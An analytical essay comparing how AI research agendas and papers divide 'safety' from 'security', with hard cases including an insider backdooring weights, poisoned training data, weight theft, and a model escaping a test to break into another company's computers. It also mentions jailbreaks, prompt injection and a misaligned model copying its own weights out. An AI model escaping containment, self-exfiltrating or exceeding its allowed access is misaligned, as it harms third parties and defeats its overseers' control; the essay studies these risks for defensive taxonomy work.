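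Research grants are a poor measure of interest in information security. A table of grants leaves out Open Philanthropy's failed search for a security specialist and a company's own spending on guards and network monitoring. Universities are good at robustness research, so it is unsurprising that money for universities went to it. The method and division-of-labour explanations predict the same imbalance in grants as the narrow-meaning explanation.

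The names of the grants are better evidence. If the word "security" had led Open Philanthropy to fund work on hostile inputs, much of the money should have gone to grants with that word in their names. Only $256,771 of the $4.24 million did, about 6 per cent. Nearly all the rest was for "adversarial robustness", so Open Philanthropy could have made almost the same grants without using the word "security".

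### Symptom and habit

The narrow meaning caused the omission only if it made a difference. If Amodei and colleagues had called their 2016 entry "hostile inputs and corrupted data" and changed nothing else, their five accident problems would have been the same. The DeepMind researchers would still have put adversaries under robustness, and the 2021 agenda would still have been a list of machine-learning research. The narrow meaning therefore looks more like a symptom than a cause of what these researchers chose to include. They mostly read and wrote machine-learning papers, and that background shaped both the security work they cited and the problems they chose.

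The method explanation best accounts for the omission across the agendas as a whole, though scope accounts for more of it in 2016. Low stakes help explain why so few people objected in the early years. The division of labour explains why those who did worry about theft, such as Zabel and Muehlhauser, mostly wanted to recruit specialists. It probably also accounts for part of the omission that the method explanation can't, since a problem is easy to leave off a list when it seems to be someone else's job.

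The new title would have mattered more to the graduate student. She would have seen that the entry covered two kinds of attack, and she might have asked about the others. The narrow meaning could therefore have made the omission harder to notice without causing it. The grant to Boneh and Tramèr and the 2020 complaint about "algorithmic defenses" both fit this account. Neither shows that anyone believed theft was covered, and no agenda author seems to have said publicly that it was.

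In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving later put "Securing model confidentiality and integrity" first among several neglected problems that need cybersecurity work. That line required no new theory, and an agenda author could have written it in 2016. Interviews with agenda authors, or early drafts of their agendas, might show whether anyone suggested it.

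## Can one taxonomy hold both meanings of security?

Qi, Huang and colleagues complained in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that different communities used "safety" and "security" inconsistently. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had treated security as a field neighbouring safety. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had placed many security problems inside safety, while some security specialists regarded safety as part of security.

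Among funders, the US National Science Foundation excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks. Neither programme had an obvious place for research on protecting a model's weights from theft, though ordinary computer security has its own funders.

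Qi and colleagues worried that such differences in usage could cause misunderstandings in policymaking. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these will cover attackers. But the officials who write the rules may come from a field like aviation, where safety means preventing accidents and security means things like screening passengers. They might then write rules that cover only accidents, without anyone noticing the omission.

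Writers have since used at least three criteria to define security: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system is its victim or its cause, and whether the thing protected is the model's weights.

### Does anyone intend the harm?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the field by intent, and explain the division with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To catch accidental errors on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message m:

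S = CRC(m)

Take a much cruder checksum that just adds up the digits. Alice writes "pay 100" and attaches a 1. If noise turns the message into "pay 700", Bob adds up the digits, gets 7 and knows that something went wrong. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message to "pay 700" and the checksum to 7, and Bob will accept both. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key k, which she shares with Bob:

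S = MAC(m, k)

Eve can't work out the right code for her altered message because she doesn't have the key. The checksum is a safety measure and the keyed code is a security measure, because only the keyed code works against someone who knows about it and is trying to get around it.

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes", despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the system's ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", and so to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. They list a model's architecture and weights among the assets to protect, and malicious insiders among the adversaries. As written, their definition of security covers both hostile inputs and weight theft.

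Theft gets less attention when they turn to research. Under "model protection", they cite the 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on copying models through queries as their reference for model theft, and give watermarking as an example of a remedy. A watermark can help an owner prove that a copy came from her model, but it doesn't stop anyone copying the file. They list access control and secure supply chains separately, so a reader could combine several entries into a plan for protecting the weights.

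Their scheme also splits misuse into safety problems, such as a chatbot giving a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and security problems, such as an attacker using prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a model reads) to make the model write malicious code.

### Is the system the victim or the cause?

Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from "malicious external actors". One incident can involve both. If an attacker poisons a self-driving car's training data, the damage to the system is a security failure. If the car then hits someone, that is also a safety failure.

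This helps with a dispute about jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot past its safeguards. Critics say a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous, so jailbreaks don't matter. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is part of the system, and an attacker who gets past it has broken that part whether or not the instructions work. Studying these breaks now helps prepare for models whose instructions do work.

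The two aims also need different tests. A chatbot's owner may tolerate a fault that one ordinary query in a million triggers, but an attacker who finds that query can cause the failure every time. A filter that removes most accidental failures therefore improves safety, even if it does nothing to stop the attacker.

Qi and colleagues base their account of security on confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the main text, their examples of what to keep confidential are training data, the hidden instructions that developers give chatbots, and users' conversations. They discuss model weights there under integrity, as something an attacker might alter. They cover keeping weights secret only in an appendix, where they mention that someone could obtain them by tricking an employee out of a password and warn that having the weights would make other attacks easier.

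### Weights under their own heading

Google DeepMind's researchers took another route. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks mainly by who has bad intentions, because this affects which remedies will work:

- Misuse: a user deliberately causes harm with an AI system, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
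- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

Intent matters here, as it does for Lin and colleagues, but the adversary may be the AI itself. The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment.

Shah and colleagues propose two main ways to protect a model against misuse. "Deployment mitigations" keep people from getting dangerous help through the normal service, and include training the model to resist jailbreaks. "Security mitigations" make the weights less likely to leave the laboratory. Developers need both because someone who has the weights can often remove the model's safeguards with some training.

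The advice on weights is ordinary information security adapted to AI. Staff should have access only while they need it. Other programs should reach the model through a narrow interface that the company can harden and monitor. Ideally, the weights should stay encrypted even while a chip is using them. Stoica and colleagues called for secure enclaves on graphics chips in 2017, and by 2025 such chips existed. Shah and colleagues name the H100 as an example. They consider enclaves easier to introduce for answering users' queries than for training, where enclaves require larger changes and make debugging harder.

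Tom Everitt worked on the 2025 paper too, and his 2018 survey had offered only work on adversarial examples as solutions for security. The 2025 paper treats resistance to jailbreaks, a form of adversarial robustness, as a deployment measure, and its "security" measures against misuse are about preventing theft.

"Security" still has at least two meanings, even within one paper. Shah and colleagues use the word again under misalignment, where it means containing the model. They suggest treating a model like an untrusted employee, by limiting its access, logging its actions and running it in a sandbox. The same passage covers outsiders who take control of a well-behaved model through jailbreaks or prompt injection, so hostile inputs come up under both misuse and misalignment.

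Other recent documents classify these problems differently. NIST's 2025 terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers leaks of model weights but not break-ins to the underlying computers. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, as Lin and colleagues quote it, defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. It counts preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes" as safety, so a criminal's misuse of a chatbot falls under safety, whereas Lin and colleagues would often call it security.

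### Four hard cases

Ordinary examples fit all these schemes fairly well. The following four are harder:

- **Insider:** an engineer plants a backdoor in a model's weights.
- **Supplier:** an intruder breaks into a company that sells training data and adds poisoned examples, which a developer then buys.
- **Theft:** a thief copies a model's weights, trains away its safeguards and uses it to attack other companies.
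- **Escape:** during a test, a developer's own model breaks into another company's computers, although nobody told it to. OpenAI reported an incident of this kind from July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Security | Probably security, though the engineer isn't an "external" actor | Misuse and misalignment |
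| Supplier | Security, but safety if the errors were accidental | Security, then safety if the model harms someone | Misalignment, and perhaps misuse |
| Theft | Security for the theft, unclear for the later harm | Security for the theft, safety for the later harm | Misuse |
| Escape | Safety for the developer, unclear for the victim | Safety | Misalignment or a mistake |

Lin and colleagues deal best with the insider, because they name insiders as adversaries. Qi and colleagues define security in terms of outside attackers, but they also want to protect weights from unauthorised changes, which surely include the engineer's. Shah and colleagues count modifying a system to do harm as misuse, so the engineer's change qualifies. But once she has finished, the cause of the bad behaviour is in the model itself, which is how they identify misalignment. Because she steals nothing, stopping her falls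 outside their definition of a security measure, although their limits on access to weights would hinder her.

Classifying problems by intent is difficult in the supplier case. Suppose the developer finds 500 pictures of stop signs labeled "speed limit". This is a security problem if an intruder changed the labels and a safety problem if a clerk did so by mistake. The developer can't tell which heading applies until somebody investigates the supplier, because the pictures, the damaged model and the first repair are the same in both cases.

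Intent is a poor basis for classifying an incident on the first day, but knowing it would help the developer decide what to do next. A clerk will probably keep making the same sort of error, which a filter can catch, but an intruder who learns about the filter will try something else, just as Eve recalculated the checksum.

The theft is easy to classify, but the later use of the model is harder. The stolen model does what its new owner wants, so nobody is attacking its data, algorithms or operations any more. The harm to other companies is also deliberate, which makes it hard to call "unintended" unless only the developer's intentions count. Lin and colleagues treat bypassing safeguards as a security matter, and that might cover removing them. It wouldn't cover a criminal who downloads a model that its developer released without safeguards and uses it for the same attacks, even though the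 victims would suffer the same harm.

Qi and colleagues treat the theft as two failures in sequence, which seems right. The developer failed to protect its system, and then the system harmed other people. Shah and colleagues connect the two failures most directly, because they want to protect the weights in order to stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

The escape is easiest to classify for Qi and colleagues, who would call it a safety failure because a system harmed the world outside it. Lin and colleagues would presumably agree as far as the developer is concerned, because the developer didn't intend the harm. The victim's staff would see it differently, because they have an intruder on their network and need the same logs, passwords and backups as they would against a criminal. But Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, and they define security in terms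 of attacks on AI systems, while the victim may not have an AI system.

In Shah and colleagues' taxonomy, the category depends on what the model knew. If it knew that its developer wouldn't want the break-in, it was misaligned. If somebody had set up the test badly and the model couldn't tell that the other company's computers weren't part of the exercise, it made a mistake, a category the paper mostly leaves aside. Investigators might need weeks to find out which it was, though a better sandbox would have helped in either case.

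Vassilev and colleagues can describe the insider as an attacker who can change the weights. They cover the supplier's poisoned data but leave the break-in that put it there to others. They also cover leaked weights better than the intrusion that leaked them. The escape isn't an attack on an AI system, so it has no clear place in their terminology.

Overlap isn't necessarily a fault. Shah and colleagues say their four areas aren't meant to be exclusive, and recommend combining the remedies when a case belongs to more than one. Their example is a misaligned AI that persuades a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory. Filing a case under two headings produces a longer list of precautions, which does no harm, but it makes it harder to count incidents or divide a budget.

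### One heading or two?

The best argument for keeping both kinds of attack under one heading is that an attacker can choose between them. Shah and colleagues describe three ways to reach a model's dangerous abilities: sending it requests, weakening its safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service, or stealing its weights. They want testers to examine all three.

Suppose that in a given year attackers have a 5 per cent chance of success through requests, 2 per cent through the adaptation service and 30 per cent through theft. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

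1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 35 per cent.

In this invented example, halving the risk from requests lowers the total risk to about 33 per cent, while halving the risk of theft lowers it to about 21 per cent. Listing the two risks under separate headings can hide this difference, because the team working on requests could report that it had cut its risk in half even though the company was hardly any safer.

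Separate headings also leave gaps. Shah and colleagues discuss model extraction in their section on securing weights, but the remedies they mention are detecting suspicious queries and limiting their number. That work probably falls to whoever runs the public service. If one team protects the weights and another protects the service, each may leave extraction to the other.

The two kinds of attack have also become more connected since the agendas of 2016 to 2021. A classifier that only labels pictures can't copy its own weights even when fooled, but today's models can write and run programs, sometimes on the developer's own computers. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could use malicious code to copy itself out, and that outsiders could take over a well-behaved model with a hostile input and use it for attacks. For a model with that much access, resisting hostile inputs is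 part of guarding the weights, which a company would miss if it assigned the two problems to departments that never spoke.

However, a broad heading doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work under it. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage their products' risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Similarly, a company that promises to invest in "AI security" could keep its promise by working only on jailbreaks, unless it had to report separately on who can copy the weights.

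Qi and colleagues also searched one of Meta's reports on its Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. This is weaker evidence, because a report can describe attacks without using the word "security", and Meta had little reason to discuss protecting model weights that it was releasing publicly.

Putting both meanings under one heading also causes problems for cooperation. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier during nuclear negotiations to share safety technology than security technology, because details of its security could reveal its weak points. The two meanings of AI security differ in much the same way. Laboratories can usually publish a training method that makes models more resistant to hostile inputs, but publishing a list of the staff and machines with access to their weights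 would help thieves. An agreement to share "AI security research" would have to specify which kind it covered, and would need even more care in Chinese or Russian, where one word (*anquan* or *bezopasnost*) means both safety and security.

The case for two headings is stronger when people assign work and money than when they test whether an attacker could succeed, which favours one heading. A single taxonomy can serve both purposes if it doesn't force each incident into one category. It could record the target, attacker and victim separately. The insider attacked the integrity of the weights, the thief attacked their confidentiality, and the escaped model attacked another company's computers. For the mislabelled stop signs, the developer could immediately record "training data" as the target and leave the attacker blank until it had spoken to the supplier.
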